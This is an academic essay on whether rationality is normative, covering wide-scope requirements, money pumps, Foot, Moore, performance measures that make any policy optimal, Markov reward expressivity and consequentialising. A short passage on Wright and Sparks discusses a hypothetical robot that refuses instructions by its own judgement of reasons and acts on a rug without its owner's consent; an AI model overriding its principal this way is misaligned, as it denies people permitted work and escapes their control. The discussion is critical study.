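Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements*, argues that reasoning depends on requirements that differ from ordinary reasons. His solution to the bootstrapping problem is to change what the "ought" applies to. Let X stand for "he intends to kill his aunt", Y for "he believes that he must buy cyanide to do so" and Z for "he intends to buy cyanide", and let O( … ) mean that he ought to make what is in the brackets true. The requirement could then take either of two forms:

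- Narrow scope: if X and Y, then O(Z).
- Wide scope: O(if X and Y, then Z).

On the narrow reading, the nephew's plan is enough to make it true that he ought to intend to buy cyanide. On the wide reading, he ought only to avoid the combination of intending to kill his aunt, believing that he needs cyanide to do it, and not intending to buy any. He can comply by intending to buy cyanide, by deciding to spare his aunt, or by no longer believing that he needs cyanide.

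O(Z) does not follow from X and Y being true. The argument would also need O(X and Y), the claim that the nephew *ought* to intend his aunt's death and believe that it requires cyanide, and that claim is false. For Kant's doctor, the matching claim may well be true. If he ought to intend to cure his patient, and ought to believe that only a certain drug will do it, he ought to intend to prescribe the drug. The wide-scope reading thus explains why the doctor ought to take the means to his end and the nephew ought not, although both would be incoherent if they kept the end and refused the means.

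Critics including Kolodny and Mark Schroeder have raised a symmetry objection, doubting that the three ways of complying are equally good. Suppose a smoker believes that he should quit but doesn't intend to. A wide-scope requirement to intend what one believes one should do lets him comply either by deciding to quit or by ceasing to believe that he should. If he drops the belief merely because it is inconvenient, he hardly seems more rational than before.

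Defenders of the wide-scope view usually accept this and add further principles, such as a requirement to follow the evidence. Way warns that these additions may bring back the original problem or make the wide-scope requirement redundant. The evidence principle doesn't seem to bring back the problem in the smoker's case, since it implies that he changed his mind in the wrong way but not that he has a reason to do anything terrible.

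Raz objects that if someone ought to do something, he has a reason to do whatever would achieve it. Intending to buy cyanide is one way for the nephew to become coherent, so he would have a reason to intend it after all. Broome replies that Raz's principle has absurd results even without the wide-scope view. It implies that someone who ought to avoid being hungry this afternoon has a reason to kill herself, because that would prevent her hunger.

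### Kolodny's question

Even if the wide-scope view gives the right account of coherence, it leaves open why anyone ought to be coherent. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny considered two main answers. Perhaps coherence helps people do other things they should do, or perhaps nobody could have beliefs and intentions without it.

Neither answer covers every case. The nephew becomes coherent by deciding to buy the cyanide, but that decision may not lead him to do anything else he should do. People often intend an end but neglect the means, and they still have intentions.

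One could say instead that people have reason to be *disposed* to be coherent, because they do better in the long run if they are. Kolodny doubts this, since people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude as easily as the right one. Even if they have reason to have the disposition, that isn't a reason to act on it every time. A householder has good reason to install a smoke alarm that goes off whenever there is smoke, but no reason to want it to go off when she burns the toast.

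Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood suspect that Kolodny is looking for the wrong kind of reason. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that philosophers who look for a selfish reason to be moral will never find one, because the reasons to be moral are moral reasons. Reasons to be rational may likewise belong to rationality itself. Way thinks this comparison is of limited help, because it is much harder to say what a reason for coherence would be than to give a moral reason. If someone asks for a moral reason, we can point to a promise she made, or to the fact that the lunch in the fridge belongs to a colleague. Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to count "psychic tidiness" among final ends such as friendship and knowledge.

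Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. On his Transparency Account, calling someone irrational draws her attention to what she already believes she has reason to do. That belief may be false, so the requirement only seems to have authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolodny and Brunero describe a case that is difficult for this account to explain. A woman knows that she ought to abandon her intention to kill her boss, but she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to kill him. Her decision goes against her own judgement about her reasons, yet it still seems to satisfy some requirement. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* also argues that the Transparency Account fails, and proposes a genuine normative role for rationality.

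Raz instead treats coherence as a standard of proper functioning. An incoherent person has something wrong with her reasoning, as a short-sighted person has something wrong with her eyes, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to be coherent on a particular occasion. Raz's view resembles Thomson's account of the toaster. Its weakness is that a diagnosis alone needn't call for a response, yet people who notice an incoherence in their own plans feel pressure to change something.

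In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) finds no satisfactory argument that rationality gives people reasons, but this doesn't prove that there are no such reasons. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* defends the view that there are, using a premise that many sceptics accept, that reasons are basic and can't be explained in other terms. If so, the failure to derive reasons for coherence from something else may not count heavily against them. But anyone could defend a reason to roll up one trouser leg in the same way, so the defence needs some independent sign that coherence matters.

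### The money pump

The money-pump argument aims to show that agents with inconsistent preferences will pay and get nothing in return. Suppose a robot taxi can wait at the airport, the bridge or the castle. It prefers the airport to the bridge, the bridge to the castle and the castle to the airport, each strongly enough to spend 1 unit of battery charge on moving to the place it prefers.

The taxi starts at the airport with 100 units. It prefers the castle to the airport, the bridge to the castle, and the airport to the bridge, so it keeps moving from one to the next, using 1 unit per move. Each cycle returns it to the airport with 3 fewer units and nothing gained, and after 33 cycles it has 1 unit left. No scoring rule for the three places could produce these preferences, because the airport would have to score more than the bridge, the bridge more than the castle, and the castle more than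 the airport.

The taxi wastes its charge because it considers one move at a time. Suppose instead that it can look ahead, that it is offered at most three moves, and that refusing one ends the series. It can predict that if it reaches the bridge, it will go on to the airport and finish with 97 units. So at the castle, it is choosing between staying there with 99 units and finishing at the airport with 97. It prefers the castle, so it stays. It has made one move, for 1 unit, and ended up somewhere it prefers to where it started.

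Looking ahead doesn't always help. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a different series of offers, which works as follows for the taxi. It is at the airport with 100 units, and a dispatcher makes three offers in order:

- The taxi can give up 1 unit and stay at the airport for the day.
- If it refuses, it can spend the day at the bridge without paying.
- If it refuses that too, it can spend the day at the castle without paying. If it turns down all three offers, it stays at the airport and keeps its 100 units.

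The taxi reasons backwards. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers the castle to the airport. The second offer is therefore a choice between the bridge and the castle, and it would take the bridge. The first offer is then a choice between the airport with 99 units and the bridge with 100. It prefers the airport, so it gives up 1 unit to stay there, even though it could have stayed for nothing.

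The taxi could avoid this loss by resolving at the start to refuse all three offers and then keeping to its plan. Critics dispute the assumption in Gustafsson's argument that a rational agent decides only by what it can still bring about, regardless of its earlier plans and refusals.

Elliott Thornley disputes it in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), which mainly targets the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a needless loss. He focuses on completeness, the requirement that an agent rank every pair of options. Suppose a second taxi prefers the airport with 100 units to the airport with 99, but has no preference between the bridge and either. It might swap the airport with 100 for the bridge, and then the bridge for the airport with 99. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it worse off.

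Thornley answers with a simple rule: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the first swap, the taxi has turned down the airport with 100, so it refuses the airport with 99 and stays at the bridge. It loses nothing and still has incomplete preferences. The rule requires the agent to remember its earlier choices, which is not hard for a machine.

The case against cyclic preferences is stronger but also limited. The first taxi has a reason to change its preferences only if it has a reason to save its charge and is likely to meet the wrong series of offers. The money pump is therefore an example of Kolodny's first answer, on which coherence is useful for something else. It doesn't show that this other thing is worth having. Consistent preferences would also stop a getaway car from losing its charge in this way, which would be worse for the bank.

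### Korsgaard on required ends

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1997) argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are also some ends we are required to have. Many philosophers instead take the requirement about means for granted, and ask only whether practical reason requires anything more.

Korsgaard criticises two traditions for failing to explain the instrumental requirement. Empiricists, who follow David Hume, can't explain how it guides anyone, she argues. A man might say he is going to learn Greek but never open a book. If his ends are whatever he wants most at the time, then whenever he does something else, learning Greek isn't his end and he makes no mistake. Because no one could ever break the requirement, it wouldn't guide anyone.

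According to Korsgaard, rationalists treat the requirement as a truth that people can recognise but can't explain how it motivates anyone. The man might agree that he ought to take the means to his ends and still not open a book. Giving him the further end of being rational wouldn't help, because he could neglect the means to that as well.

Korsgaard concludes that the authority of instrumental reason must come from a person's autonomy, his capacity to govern himself. Someone who makes learning Greek his end commits himself to it, and the commitment has to hold even on evenings when he would rather watch television. If no standard applied to ends, he could drop the end whenever the means became tiresome.

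An obvious objection to Korsgaard is that people can also fail to take the means to ends they aren't required to have. Kolodny and Brunero discuss a shopper who needs a can of beans and has two equally good ones to choose from. Nothing requires her to choose the left-hand can, but if she intends to take it and won't move her arm, something has gone wrong. This doesn't directly conflict with Korsgaard's claim, which is only that there must be *some* required ends. But she then has to explain how having other ends that are required gives the shopper a reason to reach for that can.

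If Korsgaard is right, the textbook definition of rationality can't supply an authoritative "ought" by itself. Whether an agent really ought to do something would depend on a further standard for judging its ends.

### Chess, etiquette and morality

Some standards apply to people without giving them reasons to follow them. A player who moves a bishop along a row has broken the rules of chess, even if she did it to amuse a child and had no reason not to. Philosophers call a standard *formally* normative if things can meet or fail it, and *authoritatively* normative if it gives real reason to comply.

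Philippa Foot famously used this distinction in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had set moral requirements apart because they apply to people whatever they want. Foot replied that rules of etiquette do too. For example, the rule that an invitation in the third person should be answered in the third person still applies to a guest who thinks it silly. Yet if she doesn't care about etiquette, the rule may give her no reason to comply. So the fact that moral rules apply to everyone doesn't show that they give everyone a reason to comply.

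In Foot's example, someone tells a man not to steal, although he could get away with it. When the man asks why, the other person explains that a community is much worse off if people must constantly guard their possessions. Foot thinks that if the man doesn't care how other people fare, he can consistently say that he has no reason not to steal. But she thinks the theft is morally wrong even if he has no reason to avoid it. Anyone who thinks that the owner's loss is itself a reason will find this hard to accept, and Foot later gave up the position.

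In 1972, Foot still assumed that people with an end have a reason to take the means to it. The bootstrapping problem challenges even this assumption, since the nephew has an end but seems to have no reason to buy cyanide. A sceptic who treats morality like etiquette should therefore ask whether rationality is like etiquette too.

Broome takes that possibility seriously. He points out that requirements have many sources. Convention requires people to shake hands with the right hand, Catholicism requires them not to eat meat on Fridays, and freemasonry requires its members to roll up a trouser leg. One can accept that these requirements exist without thinking that anyone has a reason to comply with them, and the authority of rationality's requirements might be open to question in the same way. Way is uneasy with the comparison, because the rules of freemasonry are historical accidents that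 one has to look up, while the requirements of rationality seem to hold necessarily and can be worked out by thought alone.

The textbook model contains both contingent and necessary requirements. The performance measure could have rewarded something else, just as a masonic rule could have been different. Once the measure and the probabilities are fixed, the action with the highest expected score follows mathematically. But that doesn't give the measure any authority. If a freemason must roll up one trouser leg and has only two, it follows necessarily that he must roll up the left or the right, but he may still have no reason to roll up either.

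Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, argues that rationality is a normative concept but not a moral one. Social scientists disagree about whether the assumption that people choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs, describes real mental processes or is only a useful fiction. Tiefensee rejects both views because calling someone rational is an evaluation. We approve of rational choices, criticise irrational ones, and expect these judgements to affect behaviour. If John intends to go to Berlin and agrees that the train would be the most rational way to get there, we expect him to take it.

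The warning is right whether or not anyone has reason to be rational. Taking the train is rational for John whether he is going to Berlin to look after his mother or to rob her. Tiefensee's evidence is weaker on whether he has a reason to be rational, since people also approve of good manners and criticise bad ones.

Tiefensee adds that some degree of rationality is necessary for being an agent, because we couldn't make sense of a creature's beliefs and desires unless they mostly fitted together. "Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in Russell and Norvig's textbook, where even a clock can be an agent. So even if people can't escape the standards of rationality because they couldn't be agents without them, the same argument doesn't apply to everything the textbook calls an agent.

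### An end that the agent cannot give up

Broome's wide-scope answer assumes that the nephew can change his mind about his aunt. A machine may not be able to do this. Suppose a burglar gives his robot the goal of opening a safe and locks that part of its program. The robot's sensors correctly show that it can open the safe only by drilling. The robot can't drop the goal and has no grounds for dropping the belief that it must drill to achieve it. So if it has intentions at all, it can become coherent only by intending to drill.

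Philosophers first discussed the problem in connection with people. Kieran Setiya's example is a smoker who is psychologically unable to give up either his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes first. The argument uses a principle that looks harmless:

- If someone ought to do something, and can do it only by taking a certain step, he ought to take that step.

The smoker ought to be coherent, and he can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes, so he ought to intend to buy them. By the same reasoning, the robot ought to intend to drill the safe. *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement to Kolodny and Brunero's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives a more alarming example, in which a ruler can't abandon his intention to stay in power and believes that he must intend to kill a rival to stay in power.

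Patricia Greenspan, who raised the problem in 1975, suggests that nobody's intentions are unchangeable. That may be true of people, but an engineer can store a machine's objective where nothing in the machine can alter it. Setiya concludes instead that the fault in incoherence lies in a person's beliefs. If intending to smoke involves believing that one will smoke, the incoherent smoker has beliefs that don't fit together, and the principle about necessary steps doesn't apply to those beliefs because it concerns action. But people can intend to do something without believing that they will. Michael Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, although he knows that he tends to ride past on "auto-pilot".

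Way would restrict the principle itself. Broome's example of the ship's master is independent evidence against the principle, since the master ought not to sound the blast if he is going to hold his course. But that example doesn't help with the robot, because once the robot intends to drill, it will carry out the rest of its plan and drill.

Bratman's own answer fits the robot better. He holds that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there from which a reason to take the means could be derived. Brunero objects that a person who doesn't know his end is fixed, and who decides to take the means after careful thought, does seem to be governing himself. But the objection is weaker if his reflection could not have changed the result,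 as is the case for a machine whose objective is locked.

The argument therefore doesn't show that the robot has a reason to drill. If it didn't intend to drill, it would be incoherent and would perform badly by the burglar's measure, but nobody has shown that either standard is authoritative. Unlike the robot, the burglar can give up the end, either by unlocking the program and changing the objective or by switching the robot off. He ought to do one or the other, since he ought not to be robbing the safe.

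### Machines that reason about ends

An engineer could instead build a machine that assesses its own ends. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Ava Thomas Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that no purely instrumental conception of rationality can solve the problems of keeping autonomous AI systems under control and in line with moral values. They welcome Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want, but think he should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that aren't good.

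Wright and Sparks want machines to respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. They say that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. They don't claim that machines could have autonomy in Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines lack now and may never have.

Their claim about intelligence may be partly a dispute over the word "intelligent". Russell and Norvig could call the machine intelligent and its ends pointless, and it would behave the same way. The practical argument is better. If a burglar owns a robot that learns his preferences perfectly, Russell's design gives the robot no reason to refuse to help with a burglary, whereas a robot that responded to the reasons against burglary would refuse.

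But such a robot might also refuse good instructions if it misjudged the reasons. Wright and Sparks agree with Russell that uncertainty about human ends is essential, but they think its role in his account is ad hoc, and that responsiveness to reasons would explain which kind of uncertainty a machine needs. In the earlier rug example, the robot did better by waiting for its owner's decision unless she was wrong more than a third of the time. Wright and Sparks's robot would count her as wrong whenever she wanted something there was no good reason to want, even if she knew her own mind perfectly. If it thought this happened more than a third of the time, it would shampoo the rug without asking her.

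## The argument that a maximising agent is an ethical agent

Wright and Sparks want to add moral reasons to the rational-agent model. The AI researcher Tarek Besold and the philosopher Sara Uckelman think the model already contains an ethical standard, under the wrong name. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue roughly as follows:

1. Utility maximisation becomes an ethical standard as soon as people use it to judge whether someone has acted well or correctly.
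2. AI researchers use it to judge how agents act, and they call it rationality.
3. So in AI, acting rationally and acting ethically are the same thing, and nobody could act rationally but unethically, or ethically but irrationally.
4. The distinction between acting rationally and acting ethically is worth keeping.
5. Therefore we should call agents that merely maximise utility "ethical", and keep "rational" for agents that reason in a broader way.

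Besold and Uckelman accept that maximising utility has no ethical quality in itself. They think it acquires one when people treat it as a norm, because utilitarians and other consequentialists use the same idea to guide behaviour.

### Norms that are not moral

The first premise overlooks norms that aren't moral, such as those of chess. A coach who judges moves by whether they maximise a player's chance of winning uses maximisation as a norm, but could praise every move the father made against his upset seven-year-old.

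The word "normative" may make the first premise look more plausible than it is. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, points out that economists use the word in two ways. It roughly means "ethical" when they contrast normative with positive economics, but when they contrast normative with descriptive theories of decision, it usually means that the theory tells people how to choose rationally. Anyone who confuses these uses will think that a norm of choice must be a moral norm.

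The fact that utilitarians also maximise doesn't make a maximising agent ethical, because utilitarians rank outcomes by everyone's welfare, while a performance measure can rank them by anything. Suppose a burglar's robot can take a family's silver or leave it. Taking it would add 3 units to the burglar's well-being and subtract 10 from the family's. If the robot's performance measure is the number of ounces of silver it brings home, it maximises that measure by taking the silver, even though this lowers their combined well-being by 7 units.

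| Action | Robot's score | Change in total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Take the silver | 200 | −7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

Taking the silver is rational by the robot's measure, and a utilitarian would condemn it. So an agent can act rationally but unethically even if utilitarianism is true.

The rational action and the right action can differ even when the robot's measure is everyone's total well-being. As the Champs-Élysées example showed, an action with the best expected result can turn out badly, and a utilitarian who judges actions by their actual results would then call it wrong.

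### What AI researchers judge

Besold and Uckelman support the second premise by citing four notions of rationality that Russell has discussed. These are perfect rationality, bounded optimality, calculative rationality (the capacity to work out the perfectly rational decision in theory, however long it takes) and metalevel rationality (the capacity to choose the best combination of computation and action). All four rely on maximising expected utility. Besold and Uckelman also say that calling an agent rational compares it with a benchmark.

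Małecka doubts that expected utility theory prescribes anything. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not present its axioms as rules people ought to follow. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented a choice problem in which participants gave extra weight to outcomes they considered certain, contrary to the theory's predictions. Some historians think economists began to treat the theory as mainly normative only after such evidence had counted against it as a description of how people choose. Others find that economists read it normatively almost from the start.

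Małecka holds that the theory can explain what "rational" means and can guide people who want to be rational in that sense. But a theory of altruistic behaviour could equally guide people who wanted to be altruistic, and nobody calls such a theory normative for that reason. By the same reasoning, the textbook definition only sorts agents into rational and irrational until somebody uses it to choose or criticise a design.

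Engineers do use a performance measure to judge agents, so the second premise is true if "judge" means grading an agent against a chosen standard. The first premise needs a stronger sense of "judge", which is to make a moral assessment. The argument seems to work only because the word has both senses.

### The new labels

Even if AI researchers had confused rationality with ethics, the new labels would not restore the distinction. Under those labels, the burglar's robot would be "ethical" because it maximises its utility function, and nobody could describe an agent as maximising its utility unethically.

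Besold and Uckelman also say they might be happy to admit that being rational entails being ethical, provided there is more to being rational than being ethical. On that view, an agent could act ethically without being rational, but it still could not act rationally and unethically.

Besold and Uckelman have a better case against the word "rational". People who call someone rational may mean that she forms her values sensibly or has the right ends, as well as that she pursues them effectively. The two also note that human reasoning involves curiosity, creativity and following rules, and that people can act without any clear goal. These are good reasons to call a maximising agent "instrumentally rational", but not to call it ethical.

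Besold and Uckelman find further support in Russell and Norvig's ranking of agent designs, which runs from reflex agents through goal-based and utility-based agents to learning agents. They take "rational" to refer to the utility-based agents, second from the top, and infer that rationality is not enough for full intelligence. However, Russell and Norvig also call their simple vacuum cleaner rational, although it is a reflex agent with no utility function. "Rational" describes how well an agent's behaviour scores, so an agent of any of these designs could be rational.

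### Their reply to the critic of consequentialism

Many philosophers reject consequentialism and will deny that a utility-maximising robot is ethical just because it maximises. Besold and Uckelman reply that it is then also unclear whether the robot is rational. Calling it rational would mean accepting that an agent can act rationally but unethically, and they say there are at least initial reasons not to accept this.

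This reply gives up too much, because it preserves the link between rationality and ethics by abandoning the argument's conclusion. The possibility of acting rationally but unethically is half of the distinction they set out to keep. A Kantian can accept that possibility, since Kant's poisoner chooses effective means to a terrible end. And if consequentialism is false and the robot therefore isn't ethical, it is hard to see why anyone should call it "ethical".

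### Human reasoning as a benchmark

Besold and Uckelman also argue that AI's norm of rationality comes from a description of how people actually reason rather than an account of how they should reason.

Besold and Uckelman start from what people want from machines. We need to understand a machine's behaviour to work with it, and we tend to fear behaviour we can't predict. We may also find a machine that is almost human eerie. The roboticist Masahiro Mori called this the "uncanny valley", and later researchers extended the idea from how machines look to how they behave. People reason imperfectly. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A perfectly rational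 machine would never make such mistakes, so it would seem strange to us and would probably fail Turing's test. Besold and Uckelman conclude that "we want it to reason as we do rather than as we ought".

The thesis fits research on machines that hold conversations or work closely with people. Its proponents admit that the evidence for the uncanny valley is inconsistent, and they allow exceptions, including pocket calculators, some translation systems and AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner. Russell and Norvig's model is also an exception, because they judge agents against ideal rationality rather than human performance. Most passengers would not want a robot taxi to share human drivers' mistakes about probability, although they might want it to signal and brake predictably.

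The two theses are also hard to reconcile. If AI's norm is utility maximisation, a machine should avoid the mistake about Linda whenever making it would lower the machine's expected score, but if the norm is to reason as people do, the machine should sometimes make that mistake.

Even where researchers do copy human reasoning, a description of how people reason doesn't by itself establish how a machine should reason. An engineer who learns that people often misjudge probabilities in a certain way still can't tell what to build until she decides that her machine should reason as people do. Besold and Uckelman give practical reasons for that decision, such as making the machine easier to understand. Imitating human reasoning perfectly wouldn't ensure that a robot was ethical, since it could imitate the reasoning of a burglar.

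### Moore's definition of right action

The resemblance between AI's standard and an ethical one is nevertheless real. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore defined an obligatory action as one that would result in more good, or less evil, than anything else the person could do instead. His definition and the textbook's have similar forms:

- Moore: action a is obligatory if and only if G(w_a) > G(w_b) for every other available action b.
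- Textbook: action a is rational if and only if E[ M | e, K, a ] ≥ E[ M | e, K, b ] for every other available action b.

Here w_a is the world that would result from a, and G is the amount of good in it. The textbook's expected score for a assumes that the agent goes on to act as well as it can. Both definitions give each available action a number that depends on how things would go, and select the action with the highest. Moore uses the actual result, whereas the textbook uses the expected one. If two actions tie for first place, neither is obligatory under Moore's definition, but both are rational under the textbook's.

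A more important difference is that the G in Moore's formula has an "ought" built into it, and M does not. Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, explains that by "good" Moore meant what ought to exist for its own sake. M can be any measure the designer chooses. If we replaced G with the number of ounces of stolen silver, the formula would imply that the robot is morally obliged to rob the family, and nobody would accept it as a definition of obligation.

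Moore argued that however we describe something, it always makes sense to ask whether it is good. Darwall applies this "open question" to action. For any goal we can describe without normative words, we can sensibly ask whether we should pursue it. A manager who knows that the fast route has the highest expected score can still wonder whether the taxi should take it. Darwall thinks belief is different, because nobody who understands what belief is can wonder whether a claim's truth bears on whether to believe it.

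Darwall also objects to the form the two definitions share. Moore treats actions as ways of producing states of the world that ought to exist, but in Darwall's view some reasons come from the claims people have on each other. If a driver promises to collect a passenger but doesn't because he could do slightly more good elsewhere, she can complain that he owed her the lift, and her complaint isn't about the total amount of good in the world. A consequentialist could reply that the total should take the broken promise into account.

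### Measures that make any policy optimal

A measure that takes broken promises into account has to record what the agent did as well as what happened afterwards. Once measures can do this, a designer can make any deterministic policy optimal. (A policy is deterministic if it always selects the same action after the same percepts.) For a policy π and a history h of everything the agent perceives and does, let

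M_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π selects at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to score 1. No history scores more than 1, so π has the highest possible expected score and is rational by the textbook definition.

The proof works for any policy π. Let π be the policy of a robot taxi that drives straight at any cyclist it sees. Suppose it meets a cyclist on 30 per cent of its trips, and each trip counts as one history. The taxi scores 1 on every trip. An otherwise identical taxi that brakes for cyclists scores 0 on trips where it meets one and 1 on the rest, so its expected score is 0.7, and braking is irrational by this measure.

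π need not be the only best policy, because policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise also score 1. A policy that chooses actions at random can never be the only best one, because its expected score is an average of the scores of the deterministic policies it mixes.

If a performance measure is constant, so that every history scores 5, then every policy has an expected score of 5 and is optimal, including kind, cruel and random ones. The moral philosopher Campbell Brown gives a similar example from ethics in *Consequentialize This* (2011), where he observes that every action maximises the number of integers, since no action could result in fewer of them.

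We therefore learn nothing about how a deterministic agent behaves from being told that it maximises some measure. If maximising some utility function were enough to make an agent ethical, the taxi that drives at cyclists would be ethical.

In the textbook, M scores sequences of environment states, which may not record the agent's actions. A clean square stays clean whether the vacuum cleaner sucks or waits, so no measure of dirt could score sucking above waiting there. To use M_π, the designer would have to include a log of the machine's percepts and actions in the description of the environment. However, real actions usually leave traces, such as noise or a drained battery, so a sufficiently detailed description of the environment may already contain enough information.

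A measure like M_π is an extreme case of what Russell and Norvig advise against, since it scores how the agent behaves, not whether it achieves what people want in the environment. But their advice concerns choosing a good measure, and an agent that maximises a bad one is still rational by their definition.

### Tasks that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Reinforcement learning designers usually score each step instead of the whole history. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

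In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and looks for a Markov reward that will make a learning agent, Bob, pursue it. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, there is at least one environment and task for which no Markov reward works.

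The main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. For instance, a guard robot visits doors A and B in turn and can ring a bell or flash a light at each. Alice wants it to use a different signal at each door so that people can tell the doors apart, but she doesn't mind which door gets the bell. Let r_A be the total reward the robot would earn at door A by always ringing there, f_A the total for always flashing there, and r_B and f_B the totals for door B.

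| Signal at A | Signal at B | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Flash | r_A + f_B | Yes |
| Flash | Ring | f_A + r_B | Yes |
| Ring | Ring | r_A + r_B | No |
| Flash | Flash | f_A + f_B | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to r_A + f_A + r_B + f_B, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no choice of rewards can do what Alice wants.

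Abel and colleagues give a second example, a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and latest move can't take account of which way it went before.

Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly all of the many small environments they tested. For each environment, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and the proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will operate in.

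Abel and Ho (2026) overstate the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where they say informally that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample. Alice can reward the first action, the second, or both equally, which covers every set of policies she could want.

These limits come from scoring each step separately. A measure that scores whole histories could give the guard robot 1 point if it uses a different signal at each door and 0 if it doesn't. The limits also don't exclude cruel policies. If the taxi's policy depends only on the current state, a designer can make that policy optimal by giving 1 point for each step on which the taxi takes the action the policy selects.

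In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues set out to identify exactly which goals satisfy the hypothesis. On their interpretation of a goal, a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how preferences extend over time. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this excludes goals that involve incomparable options. For example, a hospital manager may refuse to rank a patient's dignity against a saving of money, but a reward function has to rank any two outcomes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express narrower classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and risk-sensitive tasks.

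### Turning moral theories into maximisation

Moral philosophers have their own version of the method behind M_π. To "consequentialise" a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that the actions with the best outcomes are exactly those the theory permits. James Dreier described the method in *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which is to build whatever the theory considers relevant to an action into the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

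The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory that people should obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which she breaks one. Lying is wrong in both versions, but in the original it is wrong because God forbids it, and in the consequentialist version because its outcome ranks lower.

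Some theories need a separate ranking for each person. Suppose that Abe and Bert have each made a promise, and that exactly one of them will keep his. Common sense implies that each should keep his own promise even if the other will then break his. To produce both verdicts, a single ranking would have to place "Abe keeps, Bert breaks" both above and below "Bert keeps, Abe breaks". Consequentialisers usually respond by letting Abe's ranking differ from Bert's.

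Other verdicts may need two rankings for the same person. In an example from the encyclopedia, you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. You may take the aspirin, but giving it away also seems permissible. Suppose that taking it would relieve 10 units of pain and giving it away would relieve 3. A rule that maximises total relief requires you to take it. The alternative is to rank the outcomes both by total relief and by relief to others, and to forbid an action only if another action ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin gives more total relief (10 against 3) and giving it away gives more relief to others (3 against 0), so both are permissible. The textbook formula has only one measure, so it permits both only if they tie, and a slight change in either headache would break the tie.

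Brown denies that every moral theory can be consequentialised. He tries to make the task easy, and even lets consequentialists define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. He still finds three conditions that a consequentialist theory must meet:

- Agent neutrality: the same ranking of outcomes applies to everyone. The common-sense view about Abe and Bert violates this.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one of a person's options is always right. Some philosophers think that a parent who can save only one of her two children does wrong whichever she saves. A maximising theory can't agree, because it permits whatever comes top.
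- Dominance: this excludes, for example, a theory that tells people to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, since no ranking fits all three verdicts.

Portmore and Brown disagree partly about what counts as consequentialism, since Portmore allows rankings that differ from person to person. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* that even a theory with neutral values is logically consistent with constraints like the one on Abe. By contrast, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* claims that the method fails for standard forms of Kantian and virtue ethics. According to the paper, if the ranking leaves out something that matters in those theories, such as an agent's character, its verdicts will differ from theirs. If it includes everything that matters in them, the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

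Designers can give each robot its own performance measure, so agent neutrality is not an obstacle for machines. Risk is a harder problem, because Brown considers only actual outcomes, whereas the textbook formula uses expected scores. If a theory forbids breaking promises whatever the benefits, Dreier's method ranks avoiding a broken promise above every other consideration. A robot that applied this ranking to expected results would have to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a promise, whatever the other consequences. A finite penalty for breaking promises would let the robot take small risks, but a large enough benefit would then justify breaking a promise deliberately.

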